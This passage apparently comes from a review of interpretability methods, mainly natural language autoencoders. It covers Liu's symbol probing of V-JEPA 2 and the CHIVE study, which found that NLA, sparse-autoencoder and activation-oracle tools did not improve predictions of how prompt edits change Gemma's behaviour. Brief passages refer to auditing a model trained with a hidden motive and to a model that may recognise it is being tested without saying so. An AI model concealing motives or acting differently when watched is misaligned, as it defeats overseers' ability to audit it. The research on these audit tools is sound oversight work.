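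Liu (2026) argues in *Probing the Latent World* that image and text decoders have their own learned parameters, so nobody can tell how much of an output comes from the encoder. Liu instead assigns each representation from a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder to one of eight symbols, learned without labels, and compares how often the symbols occur for different actions. The differences were statistically significant but small, at 0.036 to 0.117 bits, whereas telling two actions apart can take up to 1 bit.

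Liu's objection holds for any single output but is too strong for comparisons between outputs. The same decoder produces the images for both actions, so a systematic difference between the images must come from the representation. As with the taxis, that difference may still reflect a correlated property.

For language models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between NLA explanations and the active features of a sparse autoencoder. They caution that this agreement is hard to measure precisely, because the explanations are often more specific than the features. A feature for Korean history would support an explanation whether it names the right chronicle or the wrong one. This helps explain why the agreement can be strong even though many details in the explanations are false.

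The attribution graph for the rigged calculator gives more specific support, but it consists of sparse autoencoder features, so it isn't a third independent method.

Probes and sparse autoencoders may miss information that a model stores in a nonlinear form, which an NLA could in principle read. But they use little enough compute that they might be practical for every token of a large training run. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider NLAs too compute-intensive for that.

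### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

An explanation of a model's behaviour should help people predict what the model will do in a slightly different situation. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tests whether interpretability tools improve such predictions beyond what people can infer from the prompt and response alone. The paper's system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour, mostly in real conversations, and then edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the output range of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. After CHIVE renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this error in only 1 of 30.

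CHIVE turns these experiments into claims that a particular edit changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues removed claims if the cause was vague, the edit changed several things at once or another agent couldn't reproduce the result. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

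A separate language model then estimated the probability of each claim from the transcript, either alone or with up to five calls to one tool. The scores below give the chance that a true claim receives a higher probability than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With Activation Oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
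| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. More tool calls, more token positions and better instructions didn't change the result for Opus, and the tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B either.

The tools influenced the predictions. In one case, a user asked what goals video streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA explanations described a list of famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. In another case, the explanations repeated a phrase that Gemma had apparently memorised, and Opus corrected its prediction. Overall, the NLA made Opus more inclined to predict that an edit would have no effect.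 Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% for edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% for those that didn't.

The NLA's output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it almost never connected them. Of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the explanations Opus chose to read stated the causal link for only three. Weaker hints of a link were more common, but they added almost nothing to what Opus could infer from the transcript.

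This result is consistent with the success of NLAs in the audit of a model with a hidden motive. Training had given that model an unusual idea that wasn't in the prompt, so finding the idea in an explanation was informative. The cause of most ordinary behaviour is already in the prompt, and the difficulty is recognising which part of the prompt matters.

Karvonen and colleagues also question how often NLAs suggest causes nobody would have considered. They described four behaviours from the original NLA study, without the causes, to two Claude models trained before its publication. For every behaviour, a model's first three guesses included the cause the NLA had pointed to in at least 60% of attempts. For the switch to Russian, Opus 4.5 guessed faulty training data first in 3 of 10 attempts. An auditor would still have to choose between the guesses, so a tool that reliably identified the right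 one would be useful. CHIVE tests this ability, and none of the three tools showed it.

The test covers only behaviour whose cause researchers can find by editing the prompt. Anyone with access to the model could make that edit and observe the result instead of predicting it. The tools matter most where no such check exists, for instance when a model may have recognised that it was being tested but not said so. Karvonen and colleagues regard their result as a bad sign for those harder cases, not as proof that the tools fail there. They also excluded steering and activation patching, because changing a model's activations is close to running the experiment itself.
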